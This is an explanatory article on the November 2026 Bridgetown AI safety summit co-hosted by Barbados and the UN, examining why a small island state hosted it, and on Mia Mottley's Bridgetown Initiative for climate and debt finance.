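# Barbados, Mia Mottley and small states at the Bridgetown AI safety summit of November 2026

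## The summit, its hosts and the terms used

The Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety was a one-day international meeting on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) and how governments can manage them. It took place on Monday 23 November 2026 in Bridgetown, the capital of Barbados. The co-hosts were the government of Barbados, represented by Prime Minister Mia Mottley, and the United Nations (UN), represented by Secretary-General António Guterres. "AI safety" here means the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether because people misuse them, they malfunction or their operators lose control of them.

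The summit's stated aim, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), was to close the gap between accelerating risks and many countries' capacity to deal with them. The article is a reprint from UN News, and the UN was one of the summit's two hosts, so this is the organisers' own account. The summit would also open discussion of Guterres's proposal for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Special Envoy for Digital and Emerging Technologies, told reporters three days before the summit that the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation, and that countries could use it to build their own safety infrastructure.

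Nationnews' *Barbados to host international AI safety summit* (2026) announced the summit in the Barbadian press on 31 October, about three weeks beforehand. Gill presented the summit as a way to use existing momentum. By his count, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, compared with three in 2017. Guterres, one of the three, has recalled that only two other leaders even mentioned AI that year. Gill also pointed to two recent appeals. Thirty-two states and the European Commission had signed a call by Norway and Finland for the control of the most advanced AI models, and 17 states and 10 AI developers had supported another appeal from a summit under the French president, Emmanuel Macron.

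### The programme

Some participants met in Bridgetown and others joined by video. Guterres gave the opening speech. According to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026), he argued that safeguards had fallen behind the technology. He wanted countries to use comparable evaluations and common terminology and to learn from serious incidents, while leaving room for national approaches to differ. He and Mottley also held a public conversation, and he spoke to reporters at the close.

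The second of at least two roundtables covered access, inclusion and linguistic diversity, according to UN News, which explained that developing countries fear missing out on AI's benefits. Mottley treated access to AI and protection from it as a single problem. 谭 (2026), in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, a Chinese-language dispatch for the state news agency Xinhua, reported her argument that a country unable to understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its own people. Access is an unusual topic for a meeting with "safety" in its title, since it can look separate from protection, or even opposed to it.

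The organisers kept military uses of AI off the agenda, but Guterres raised them. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), another UN News reprint, reports that he warned in Bridgetown that two countries and a limited number of companies have the capacity to weaponise AI, and that he repeated his support for a ban on autonomous weapons. The exclusion therefore applied to the formal discussions and did not restrict the hosts' own remarks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres asked the UN Security Council the following day for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument covering lethal autonomous weapons.

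The organisers promised only calls to action and pledges, and did not plan a negotiated outcome. At many UN meetings, delegations bargain over a text, often line by line, and then adopt it, so each government has at least accepted the wording. Without such a text, the Bridgetown organisers could hold the summit quickly and avoid a fight over drafting, but no state committed itself to anything merely by attending. The same limit applies to the document the summit produced, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity.

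### Who took part

The UN expected some 150 participants. 谭 later reported more than 250, from government bodies, technology companies, AI safety institutes (which test advanced models), academia and civil society. Neither figure comes with a breakdown. The summit was hybrid, so the forecast may have covered mainly people in the room and the later count may have included those on video, but this is a guess. The Xinhua story has a Mexico City dateline, so its figure more likely came from the organisers than from a reporter's own count. It is still the better figure because it dates from after the event.

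The coverage names few of the 250. Apart from the two hosts, the best-documented contributors were not in Barbados. Macron said in a video message that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the French appeal, the Paris Call for AI Security. Each figure was one higher than Gill's count on the Friday. Brad Smith, the vice chair and president of Microsoft, also spoke by video. allAfrica reports his view that AI was in some ways outrunning safety but still needed to spread faster, especially in the global South.

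The evidence is thinner for the other expected guests. The UN announced that ministers from Norway and Finland would attend, but did not name them. In Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*, the Finnish minister Lulu Ranne says that the summit heeded the Norwegian and Finnish call. She could have said this from Helsinki, so it does not establish that she took part. The UN also promised heads of AI safety institutes and members of its scientific panel on AI. 谭's list shows that safety institutes sent representatives, but does not give their rank.

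The attendance of the United States and China matters most, because so much of the AI industry is in those two countries. The UN said beforehand that a senior diplomat would represent the United States, but that it expected "experts" from China, which does not necessarily mean an official delegation. It is unconfirmed whether any of them attended. Neither the Chinese-language dispatch nor Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) mentions an American or a Chinese participant. China's state agency would probably have mentioned a prominent Chinese speaker, so the omission is weak evidence that there wasn't one. It is even weaker evidence that no Chinese experts sat in the audience or joined online, since both reports are only a few paragraphs long.

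### Barbados, Mottley and Guterres

Barbados is an island in the eastern Caribbean with about 280,000 people. It became independent from Britain in 1966 and a republic on 30 November 2021, when a president replaced Queen Elizabeth II as head of state. The presidency is largely ceremonial, and the prime minister runs the government. The World Bank classes the country as high-income, although its leaders speak alongside those of much poorer states.

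Mottley has been prime minister since May 2018 and is the first woman to hold the office. At the summit she was a host and an advocate. She chaired no UN body on AI and spoke for a government that buys AI systems from abroad, as most governments do.

Guterres, a former prime minister of Portugal, became Secretary-General in January 2017. His second term ends on 31 December 2026, less than six weeks after the summit. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that he called on countries to develop the risk framework within twelve months, nearly all of which will fall under his successor. A Secretary-General can propose and convene, but only the member states can agree to a framework, so the proposal now depends on governments and on a successor who may have other priorities.

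### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The hosts relied on two UN bodies that existed before the summit, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Kashmir Life's *UN Chief Urges Human Control Over AI as Global Governance Push Advances* recounts that the idea for them came from a 2024 UN report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, and that the General Assembly, in which all 193 member states have a vote, created both by a resolution in August 2025. The Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, came between the report and the resolution. In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, Guterres names the Compact and the wider Pact for the Future as the source of the mandate.

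The Scientific Panel assesses evidence. Its forty members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity, independently of any government or company. It presented its first report, which Xinhua called preliminary, in Geneva on 6 July 2026. The main warning, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026), was that safeguards are failing to keep pace with what AI systems can do. *From AI to 'killer robots'*, published by the UN information office UNRIC, reports that the Panel also warned that the technology might do "catastrophic harm", either by itself or in the hands of people who mean to misuse it. On 22 November, the day before the summit, the Panel released a shorter brief on how countries can build AI capacity, which Guterres drew on in his opening speech.

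The Global Dialogue is a forum for governments, which companies, academics and civil society also attend. Its first session, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, covered AI's opportunities and risks, the divides between countries, international cooperation and human oversight. The next is due in New York in 2027. The Dialogue deals only with civilian AI, and the Bridgetown organisers later set the same limit. Two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, coordinate its secretariat. According to IISD, a research institute that follows UN meetings, the purpose was to make governance reflect the priorities of all nations, not just the most technologically advanced.

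Guterres said in Bridgetown that 111 of the countries at the first session had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. That is more than half the UN's membership. The figure measures only attendance, and a country can attend without changing anything, but it shows how few governments had taken part in earlier talks.

Neither body can make rules that bind a state or a company. Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that the Dialogue gives every country a voice and the Panel gives them all the same evidence. He wanted governments to use the two to agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods of checking risks. The Bridgetown summit was not a session of the Dialogue, and the Panel did not write the summit's conclusions.

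### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that qualifies one year may not qualify the next. A few companies in a few countries build these models. A state like Barbados can regulate how people use them within its borders, but the developers, their engineers and their data centres are in other jurisdictions.

Compute is the processing power needed to train, test and run AI models. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), specialised chips that perform many calculations in parallel. Discussions of compute usually focus on what a country needs to build AI. In a briefing before the summit, Gill said that many countries lack the computing power and talent to develop models, and also lack the capacity to test models that others have developed.

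Local evaluation tests whether an AI system works safely in a country's own languages, institutions and conditions. Suppose a health ministry in Barbados buys a system that answers patients' questions. The developer may have tested it thoroughly in standard English, but many Barbadians also speak Bajan, an English-based creole. A patient who describes chest pain in Bajan may get a worse answer than the developer's results would suggest. Writing about the Panel's November brief, allAfrica reports that models still perform far worse, and can be less safe, in a wide range of languages, including Caribbean creoles.

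An incident response team is a group of specialists who deal with cyberattacks and other digital failures. When an attack shuts down a hospital's records or a bank's payment system, the team works out what happened, stops it from spreading and repairs the damage. Gill, citing the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, said that high-income countries have 500 such teams and low-income countries have six. Barbados is in the high-income group, but these totals do not show how well protected it is.

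Small island developing states (SIDS) are a group of small island and low-lying coastal countries that the UN has recognised since 1992. They share economic and environmental vulnerabilities, namely small home markets, heavy dependence on imports, and exposure to storms and rising seas. Just under forty states belong, from Haiti, one of the poorest countries in the Americas, to Singapore, one of the richest in the world. Barbados is one of the more prosperous members and resembles the others mainly in being small. A government that serves 280,000 people has few specialists to spare for a new technology and little bargaining power with the companies that sell it.

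## Why a small island state co-hosted

No public account of how Barbados became the co-host has come to light. It is unclear whether Guterres approached Mottley or she approached him, when they agreed, and whether the UN considered anywhere else. According to Global Issues' report of the UN briefing three days before the summit, the UN gave reasons for holding a summit but not for holding it in Barbados. An explanation may yet appear in a Barbadian government statement or an interview.

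Mottley and Guterres could have discussed the summit in September, when both were in New York around the General Assembly's high-level week, but nothing shows that they settled the matter there. Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026) reports that Guterres urged competitors in AI to work together on its dangers and warned of a "race to the bottom on AI safety". Mottley spoke that week at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, according to Jamaica Observer's *Mottley says national, regional responsibilities behind decision* (2026). The Barbadian press announced the summit about five weeks later.

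### The reasons the hosts gave

In his public conversation with Mottley, allAfrica reports, Guterres said that power used to move between countries and is now moving from governments to a small number of companies and individuals. He argued that the UN had the right to lead the response because it is the only body that represents the whole world. He had made the same case in an interview about the UN's 2024 report on AI, telling GZERO Media that others have the power and money but lack the UN's legitimacy and its ability to bring everyone together.

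He also admitted a weakness in this case. Grenada Chronicle's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026), a reprint from Al Jazeera, quotes him as saying in Bridgetown that the institutions of global governance match the world of 1945, and that the UN too needs reform. The two positions are compatible, since an organisation can include every country and still have outdated machinery. Universal membership gives the UN a claim to hold the discussion, but doesn't show that it can act on the result.

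Mottley argued that small states often lack "the opportunity to share perspective in the rules that affect them". According to Xinhua, she also wanted every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

At the closing press conference, Mottley said that Barbados's slave code of 1661 was the first legislation anywhere to treat human beings as property. Verum Signal's fact check, *UN Secretary-General Guterres Press Conference* (2026), rated this as overstated because the code was the first comprehensive one of its kind in the English empire, but not the first in the world. The fact check lists the claims it covers but not the full answers, so we can only guess how she connected the code to AI. She may have meant that Barbadians know what can happen when the law serves those who profit from a new system. Later, when a reporter asked how Barbados was keeping pace with AI, she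 said that the country had been digitising many of its records over the last three to four years, including transatlantic slave records. Neither remark explains why the summit was in Barbados, and the hosts' main arguments, about legitimacy and exclusion, would apply equally well to Fiji or Malta.

### The argument from voice

Nobody at the summit set out the case for a small host as a formal argument, but the hosts' remarks suggest one with three premises:

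1. States exposed to AI's risks should have a say in its rules.
2. Small states are exposed to those risks but are mostly absent when others discuss the rules.
3. Hosting a summit within the UN gives small states a say.

If all three hold, there is a good reason to put such a summit in a small state.

The opening premise rests on what political theorists call the all-affected principle, which holds that people affected by a decision should have some part in making it. Gill put this in practical terms before the summit, saying that a couple of places may develop the models but "the risk can travel anywhere". The principle leaves open how much say each state should have. If influence is proportional to the number of people at risk, Barbados gets almost none and India gets far more than all the small island states together. If every state has an equal say, as in the General Assembly, 280,000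 Barbadians count for as much as 1.4 billion Indians. The United States and China could also argue that companies in their countries would bear most of the cost of any rules.

A more modest defence is that small states can provide useful information. If a medical chatbot gives bad answers in Bajan, a clinic in Bridgetown will probably notice before an engineer in California does. Whoever writes the rules needs to hear about such failures, whatever one thinks about the rights of small states. This argument supports consulting those states, but isn't enough to justify giving them a vote.

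Barbados can already regulate the use of AI within its borders, so the case for giving it a say is strongest on how developers abroad train, test and release their models.

### Who has been absent

The main evidence that countries had been absent from AI discussions came from Guterres, who said 111 had never taken part in one before the Global Dialogue in July. At the Dialogue, he had warned that most countries "have had no say in decisions that will shape their futures", Ajker Patrika reported.

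Guterres probably had in mind the summits and clubs where richer countries do much of their work on AI. The UN's 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, looked at seven prominent initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 belonged to none, which is close enough to 111 to make this reading plausible. Taken literally, his figure is hard to believe. UNESCO's member states, then 193, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, and the General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI by consensus in March 2024. Diplomats from many of the 111 countries must have attended some of those discussions.

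Even on that reading, the figure reflects poorer countries at least as much as small ones. If every small island developing state had been a newcomer in Geneva, more than seventy of the 111 would still have been other kinds of country.

Twenty-eight countries signed the declaration at the first AI safety summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park in 2023. Singapore was the only small island developing state among them, and no Caribbean country signed.

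Attendance has widened since then. Trinidad and Tobago's government chose Dominic Smith, a minister whose title includes artificial intelligence, to represent it at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, according to TTT's *Senator Dominic Smith To Represent T&T AT AI Impact Summit 2026*. The United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) lists the Dialogue's two co-chairs as Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, which has about 1.4 million people. Mottley's "often" is therefore about right, since "never" would have been wrong by 2026.

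### What a co-host gains

Having "a say" can mean at least four things. A seat is the right to attend. A voice is the chance to speak and have others listen. Control of the agenda is the power to choose the topics and speakers. A vote is a share in the decision. A state can have any of these without the next.

Hosting added little to Barbados's right to a seat in international discussions, because the country already had one in the General Assembly and could attend the Global Dialogue. It could speak at the Dialogue, but there were no binding decisions to vote on.

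Co-hosting gave Barbados a much larger voice. During the General Assembly's high-level week, a prime minister of Barbados competes for attention with the leaders of more than 190 other countries. In Bridgetown, Mottley shared a stage with the Secretary-General and took questions beside him at the close, and the UN's news service carried her views to an international audience.

It is harder to judge how far Barbados controlled the agenda, because no published record shows who chose the topics or speakers. The roundtable on access, inclusion and linguistic diversity closely matches Mottley's concerns, but the risk management framework was Guterres's proposal. Some of the agenda also seems to have come from northern Europe. The Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had issued a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which Telecompaper identifies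 as the appeal that the Finnish minister thought the summit had heeded. Mottley reported that participants wanted support for an international initiative on much the same subject, keeping frontier models under human control. In Barbados Today's *Do they really think Skynet is coming?* (2026), the local columnist Robert Chase called the whole event "UN-led". A reasonable guess is that Barbados had real influence over the sessions on access and rather little over those on frontier models.

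The meeting decided nothing, so no state gained a vote, and Barbados was equal to the United States only in that respect. This also spared the hosts a public failure like that of COP31, the UN climate conference in Antalya, which had collapsed the day before after countries split over whether the deal should mention fossil fuels. Those talks work by consensus, so each small island can object to a text it dislikes, but that did not get the islands an agreement. A formal say is worth less than it seems when the states with the most at stake can refuse to agree.

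Another gap in the argument is that hosting gives a say only to the host, while the premise is about small states in general. Haiti and Kiribati did not choose Barbados to speak for them. A reporter at the press conference asked whether small states need enforceable rules on AI and whether Barbados would lead the effort to get them. A few minutes later, Mottley pointed out that the Climate Vulnerable Forum, which Barbados chairs, has 77 member countries. But those countries came together over climate change, and there is no sign that they have asked Barbados to represent them on AI.

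The third premise is therefore too strong. Co-hosting gave Barbados a much louder voice and probably some influence over the agenda. Whether other small states benefited depends on how Barbados used that voice and influence.

### Earlier hosts

Barbados was an unusual choice of host compared with the hosts of the main series of AI summits, which national governments have run outside the UN. The Bridgetown summit was not part of that series.

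| Year | Host | Main theme |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Britain (Bletchley Park) | Risks from frontier AI and ways to test for them |
| 2024 | South Korea (Seoul), with Britain | Safety pledges by companies and cooperation between safety institutes |
| 2025 | France (Paris) | Benefits alongside risks, and the digital divide |
| 2026 | India (New Delhi) | Access, skills and economic development |

The two earliest summits were mainly about danger. In Seoul, sixteen frontier model developers signed safety commitments, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). SecurityWeek's *AI Companies Make Fresh Safety Promise at Seoul Summit* reported that governments also agreed to link their publicly backed safety institutes in a network. France broadened the subject. Its envoy, Anne Bouverot, wanted to reduce the risks and also help AI towards good outcomes, as she explained in French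 Tech Journal's *Special Envoy*.

Safety had largely dropped off the agenda by the New Delhi summit. CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out that the Bletchley declaration uses the words "risk" and "safety" repeatedly, while the Delhi declaration uses neither. India chose the theme "people, planet, and progress" and presented the meeting as the first major AI summit in the global South, according to Digital Watch's *Leaders' Plenary* (2026). Guterres's message there, as summarised in Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026), was that a few wealthy countries or billionaires cannot settle AI's future alone. He made this argument for giving more countries a voice nine months before Bridgetown, without referring to Barbados.

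Each of the four earlier hosts has more than 50 million people and an AI industry to promote. Barbados has neither, so it had less to promote. Safety meetings in rich countries attract the suspicion that the leaders in a technology want rules that will keep others from catching up. The location may also have helped with this, because it is hard to accuse a Caribbean government of that when it is asking for more access to AI. Neither host gave this as a reason, but it would explain why a meeting that returned to the subject of safety after New Delhi took place in a developing region.

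### Other small states made the same case

Two months before the summit, Sebastian Bastian, the Bahamas' minister for innovation and national development, made a similar argument in New York. The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026) reports that he wanted small island states to help design global AI projects from the start. He argued that better hurricane forecasts and early warnings are useful to the Bahamas only if Bahamians can run and maintain the systems that produce them. He also suggested that Caribbean countries pool their technical experts while each government keeps control of its critical decisions.

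Bastian mostly asked for a part in designing projects, a slightly different emphasis from Mottley's request for a part in making rules. A small state can evidently get a hearing without hosting an event, since he was the only representative of a member state on his panel, alongside UN officials, Google DeepMind and GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body.

The Caribbean Community (CARICOM), the regional bloc to which Barbados and the Bahamas belong, has begun to organise on AI. Mottley said in Bridgetown that its heads of government had agreed to set up a commission to advise on a regional approach, and Verum Signal confirmed this from the communiqué of their 51st meeting. In the invitation to its July forum in Trinidad, the Caribbean Telecommunications Union called for "coordinated regional action" and presented AI as a question of Caribbean sovereignty. At a workshop in Anguilla, delegates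 from Barbados, Belize, Saint Lucia and several other parliaments approved a list of priorities, including teaching parliamentarians enough about AI to judge its risks. CPA UK, a Commonwealth parliamentary body, published the list with UNESCO.

Singapore started earlier than Barbados and has far more money. It founded the Forum of Small States at the UN in 1992, and the group now has 108 members, most with fewer than ten million people. In September 2024 Singapore and Rwanda used the forum to launch an *AI Playbook for Small States*, which advises on adopting and governing AI with few staff and small budgets. Singapore also contributes to the technical side of safety. At a panel in February with its digital minister, the moderator credited the country with work ranging from a guide for South-East Asian governments to the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities for AI safety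 (Teo, 2026, *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*).

Mottley was therefore voicing a common position, which somewhat strengthens her claim to speak for more than Barbados. It also means that the argument for giving small states a voice cannot explain why Barbados was chosen, because it applies equally well to Singapore or the Bahamas.

### The reasons that outsiders can only infer

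The end of Guterres's term best explains the date. Al Jazeera reported that he had become more vocal about AI as his departure approached, and that he intended to tell his successor that humanity must control AI to keep control of its world. The next session of the Global Dialogue is in 2027, after he leaves office. If he wanted to launch the framework himself, he needed a separate meeting before the end of December, and he only had time to arrange one without a negotiated text. He also could not count on a sympathetic successor. The Security Council had still not settled on a candidate by 4 December, after a tenth informal poll (Brunnstrom 2026, *Latin America, Caribbean bloc says 'we have the merit' to head UN*). This explains the November date but not the location, since Guterres could have held the summit in New York.

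The Scientific Panel's presence is a weaker clue. The UN expected some members at the summit, and the Panel released its brief on AI capacity the day before. If the Panel had already planned to meet in Barbados that week, adding a summit would have been cheap and convenient. But UN News's report of the UN briefing did not mention a separate Panel meeting, and the members may have travelled because of the summit.

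Neutrality between the United States and China is a more serious explanation. It may have made Barbados acceptable, but it can't explain why Barbados was chosen over other neutral countries. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing paper from July, describes the two powers as drifting apart, and a summit in either would have looked partisan. Barbados has no frontier developer to protect. It depends heavily on American and British tourists and joined China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme in 2019, so it has reasons to stay on good terms with both sides. But most UN members could claim something similar, and larger countries were available. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* (2026) reports that some experts saw Canada as a possible leader on AI safety.

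Mottley's own standing was probably part of the reason. She was already well known at the UN for the Bridgetown Initiative, her campaign to reform climate finance. People took her seriously enough as a possible Secretary-General that she explained at the Council on Foreign Relations why she had not run, citing her responsibilities to Barbados and the Caribbean. When she met the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, in June 2026, his office described Barbados as "a leader in the region", although governments tend to praise each other in such statements. In September 2024 she also addressed the Summit of the Future, where member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, one of the agreements behind the UN's work on AI. In her speech, which appears in the Barbados Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister of Barbados Addresses the Summit of the Future* (2024), she cited the African philosophy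 of Ubuntu, the idea that each person's humanity depends on everyone else's, as a reason for countries to look for common solutions.

Mottley's connections meant she could expect a better response to invitations than most leaders of small countries. Barbados had also hosted the UN's conference on trade and development in October 2021, partly in Bridgetown and partly online, and Guterres had travelled there for it. The UN staff had little time to organise a hybrid summit, so that experience may have mattered as much to them as any argument about giving small states a voice.

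## What Mottley's climate finance campaign shows about small-state influence

The Bridgetown Initiative, which Mottley launched in September 2022, is a programme to change how poor and climate-vulnerable countries borrow. It is the best evidence of what a prime minister of Barbados can get from institutions controlled by much larger countries, because four years have passed and its results can be counted.

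### A default and a new kind of bond

The Initiative grew out of Barbados's debt crisis. A week after Mottley took office in 2018, her government stopped paying its foreign commercial creditors. *Barbados' 2018–19 Sovereign Debt Restructuring* (Anthony, Impavido and van Selm 2020), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, put public debt at 158 per cent of GDP, about twice its level a decade earlier. In October 2019 the foreign creditors agreed to write off 26 per cent of their claims.

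Most of the new bonds contained a natural disaster clause. If a hurricane, flood or earthquake triggers a large enough payout from the Caribbean Catastrophe Risk Insurance Facility (CCRIF), a regional insurance fund, Barbados can postpone two years of payments and add the interest to the debt. But holders of half the foreign bonds can block a postponement. Barbadian general insurers argued that they would need cash after a storm as much as the government would, and they received some bonds without the clause.

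Barbados followed Grenada, which had put a hurricane clause in its bonds in 2015, but Mottley began promoting the idea at once. GlobalCapital's *Make debt climate-resilient, says Barbados PM after restructuring agreement* reports that she hoped other vulnerable countries would do the same.

### What she asked for

In July 2022 Mottley and her adviser Avinash Persaud, an economist, met academics and officials from international organisations in Bridgetown. The meeting produced a one-page document, the Barbados Prime Minister's Office's *Urgent and Decisive Action Required for an Unprecedented Combination of Crises* (2022). Mottley wanted the IMF to ease its limits on emergency loans and to open a planned fund, the Resilience and Sustainability Trust, by October 2022. She wanted countries to pass on at least $100 billion of unused special drawing rights (SDRs), a reserve asset that the IMF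 creates and distributes to its members. She also wanted development banks, which lend to governments for projects such as roads and flood defences, to lend another $1 trillion. Her other proposals were disaster clauses in all debt, grants for rebuilding after climate disasters, and a new $650 billion issue of SDRs to support low-carbon investment.

The demands grew in later versions. The Barbados Prime Minister's Office's *Bridgetown 2.0* (2023) set targets that included $500 billion a year of official development lending, $1.5 trillion a year of private investment and $100 billion of new capital for the development banks. It dropped the $650 billion issue of SDRs. Version 3.0, released in September 2024, estimated that developing countries needed $1.8 trillion a year for climate and nature and $1.2 trillion for other development goals, according to The Star's *Barbados PM Mottley calls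 for new World Bank emergency liquidity facility* (2024). It also proposed taxes on polluters and the very rich, as Devex's *Barbados' Bridgetown 3.0 recommends taxing emitters and the superrich* reported.

Some of the changes were responses to criticism. Michael Jacobs, a political economist at the University of Sheffield, says in Dialogue Earth's *Bridgetown at 3* that some low-income countries found the original proposals less relevant to them, and that Barbados listened. Version 3.0 also challenged the use of income per head to decide who qualifies for cheap finance, according to Barbados Today's *Bridgetown Initiative 3.0 unveiled to tackle debt, climate crises* (2024). Low-income countries' interests differ from Barbados's here, because the rule hurts Barbados, which counts as high-income, much more than it hurts Haiti.

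### Disaster clauses

Mottley's demand for disaster clauses got furthest. At the General Assembly in September 2022, she urged leaders to "use the power of the pen" and write them into developing countries' debt, UN News (2022) reported. In June 2023, at a Paris summit that Mottley had helped Macron convene, the World Bank announced that it would offer them. Climate Home News' *World Bank to suspend debt repayments for disaster-hit countries* quotes her there as saying, "Nine months ago, no one was speaking about natural disaster clauses". Mottley had in fact been speaking about them since 2019, but the nine months between her General Assembly speech and the announcement was still fast for the World Bank.

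Mottley wanted all debt to include clauses letting borrowers defer payments after a disaster, but the World Bank offered them only to 45 small states, and at first only on new loans. It extended the offer to existing loans in late 2023. The borrowers still found the terms too strict, because a cyclone or earthquake had to reach a set magnitude before they could defer payments. GlobalCapital's *World Bank to scrap parametric triggers for loan relief after climate disasters* reported that the Bank would accept a declared national emergency instead of a set magnitude. In November 2024 the Bank widened the clauses to cover all catastrophes. By then 14 of the 45 countries had signed up and one, St Vincent and the Grenadines, had deferred payments, according to Caribbean National Weekly's *World Bank Expands Lifeline for Caribbean and Small Countries*.

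Take-up has been slow since. In an April speech to a meeting that Mottley attended, the World Bank's climate director said that 22 countries had signed up and that there had still been only one deferral (Fergusson 2026, *16th V20 Ministerial Dialogue*). More than half of the eligible governments had not taken an option that the Bank says costs them nothing.

Private lenders have adopted the pause clause less widely. When Hurricane Melissa devastated Jamaica in October 2025, some of the country's recent development bank loans had the clause but its international bonds did not, as IFR's *Jamaica's debt lacks vital pause clause* (2025) reported.

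### How a deferral works

Grenada was the first country to use a disaster clause in a government bond. Hurricane Beryl struck on 1 July 2024 and caused damage and losses of about $220 million, or 17 per cent of GDP. On 16 July CCRIF paid the government $44 million. According to the finance ministry's notice to bondholders, reproduced in The New Today's *Deferral of payment due to Beryl*, Grenada could defer bond payments because it had received an insurance payout and its modelled loss was above $15 million. Since the loss was also above $30 million, the deferral covered the next two payments, due in November 2024 and May 2025.

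Those payments came to just over $12.5 million on a $112 million bond, according to the Reuters figures in The Royal Gazette's *Grenada uses hurricane clause to postpone debt payment* (2024). Grenada still owes the money, and the bond pays 7 per cent interest. Suppose the two payments were equal, at $6.25 million each, and Grenada repays both in May 2030:

- The November 2024 payment is 5.5 years late, which costs 6.25 × 0.07 × 5.5, or about $2.4 million.
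- The May 2025 payment is 5 years late, which costs 6.25 × 0.07 × 5, or about $2.2 million.

Grenada would then pay about $4.6 million in extra interest for having $12.5 million when it most needed cash. The cost should be lower, since Reuters reported that Grenada will repay the money in stages up to 2030. A bondholder who could have earned 7 per cent elsewhere loses nothing. This is what Barbados meant by a "net-present-value neutral" clause in version 2.0, and it helps explain why lenders accept such clauses.

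The IMF's *Grenada 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026) lists emergency money of $55.5 million from CCRIF (including payments to state-owned utilities), $20 million from a World Bank credit line and $12 million from the bond clause. The clause provided about a seventh of this money and covered about 5 per cent of the losses. Emily Wilkinson of ODI, a London think tank, argues in Climate Home News' *In a world first, Grenada activates debt pause after Hurricane Beryl destruction* that lenders should cancel some repayments after a disaster, because a delay "only kicks the can down the road". She is right that the clause does nothing about a debt that is already too large, but it does help a government that is short of cash in the month after a hurricane.

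Grenada's clause also came seven years before the Bridgetown Initiative, so Mottley can take little credit for the best-known success of the idea she promoted.

### The IMF trust and the development banks

The IMF opened the Resilience and Sustainability Trust in 2022, as Mottley had asked, and Barbados was one of the first borrowers. The trust makes long-term loans for reforms that prepare a country for climate change and other slow-moving threats. The idea was not hers, and she was asking the IMF to finish something it had already begun. The IMF's *Resilience and Sustainability Trust* lists a public event on the proposal in October 2021, almost a year before the Initiative.

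The money has been slow to reach borrowers. By July 2025 countries had pledged about SDR 35.8 billion (roughly $49 billion) to the trust, according to the Commonwealth Secretariat (2026). By the end of that year the IMF had committed SDR 10.66 billion (about $14.5 billion) to borrowers. *The IMF and Climate Change* (IMF Independent Evaluation Office, 2026) puts this at 48 per cent of the demand expected between 2022 and 2027. A borrower must have a regular IMF programme, with its conditions, and can usually borrow no more than 150 per cent of its quota (its share of the IMF's capital). For Barbados that is about $200 million.

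The demand for another $1 trillion from the development banks is harder to judge, because the 2022 text set no period for it. The banks have taken steps to lend more from their existing capital, as a review for the G20 group of large economies had recommended. In April 2024 the heads of ten development banks estimated that such steps could add $300 billion to $400 billion of lending over a decade, still well short of $1 trillion. The banks have received nothing close to the $100 billion of new capital. Boston University's *What is in the Financing for Development Zero Draft* describes rich countries as reluctant to commit money from their budgets.

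The demands that needed new public money mostly failed. The IMF has not issued the $650 billion in SDRs. The UN did create a fund for loss and damage from climate change, but Dialogue Earth put total contributions at $495 million around the Initiative's third anniversary, compared with the $100 billion a year that Barbados wanted in version 2.0. Twelve days before the AI summit, Mottley was still complaining about the shortfall, telling leaders at COP31 that "pledges are not payments" (Williams, 2026, *Mottley urges action as climate pledges decline*).

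US opposition has since made further progress harder. The US Treasury's *Quarterly Report to Congress on International Monetary Fund Lending* records that in December 2025 the United States abstained when the IMF's board reviewed Côte d'Ivoire's loan from the trust, but approved the country's ordinary IMF loans. The review passed despite the abstention.

### How she did it, and how much credit she deserves

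Mottley's proposals were unusually specific, naming the institution that had to act and often a sum or a date. Persaud (2022) described five of them as achievable within 18 months. An article in Just Money's *Sovereign Debt Architecture, Suspended* (2022) attributes this partly to the fact that they did not require immediate transfers from taxpayers in rich countries. Barbados also assigned staff to the work in a Bridgetown Initiative Unit with its own director.

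Mottley looked for allies beyond the small islands. Guterres presented version 2.0 with her in April 2023 (United Nations, *With clock ticking for the SDGs, UN Chief and Barbados Prime Minister*), so the two had campaigned together for more than three years before they hosted the AI summit. Macron hosted the Paris meeting. Apart from the small drafting session in Bridgetown, she mostly used events that others had organised, including the General Assembly and the COP27 climate conference in 2022. Barbados still works this way. Ten days before the AI summit, *Barbados-led trade declaration adopted* (Cumberbatch, 2026) reported that the World Trade Organisation had adopted a declaration that Barbados led in partnership with Australia.

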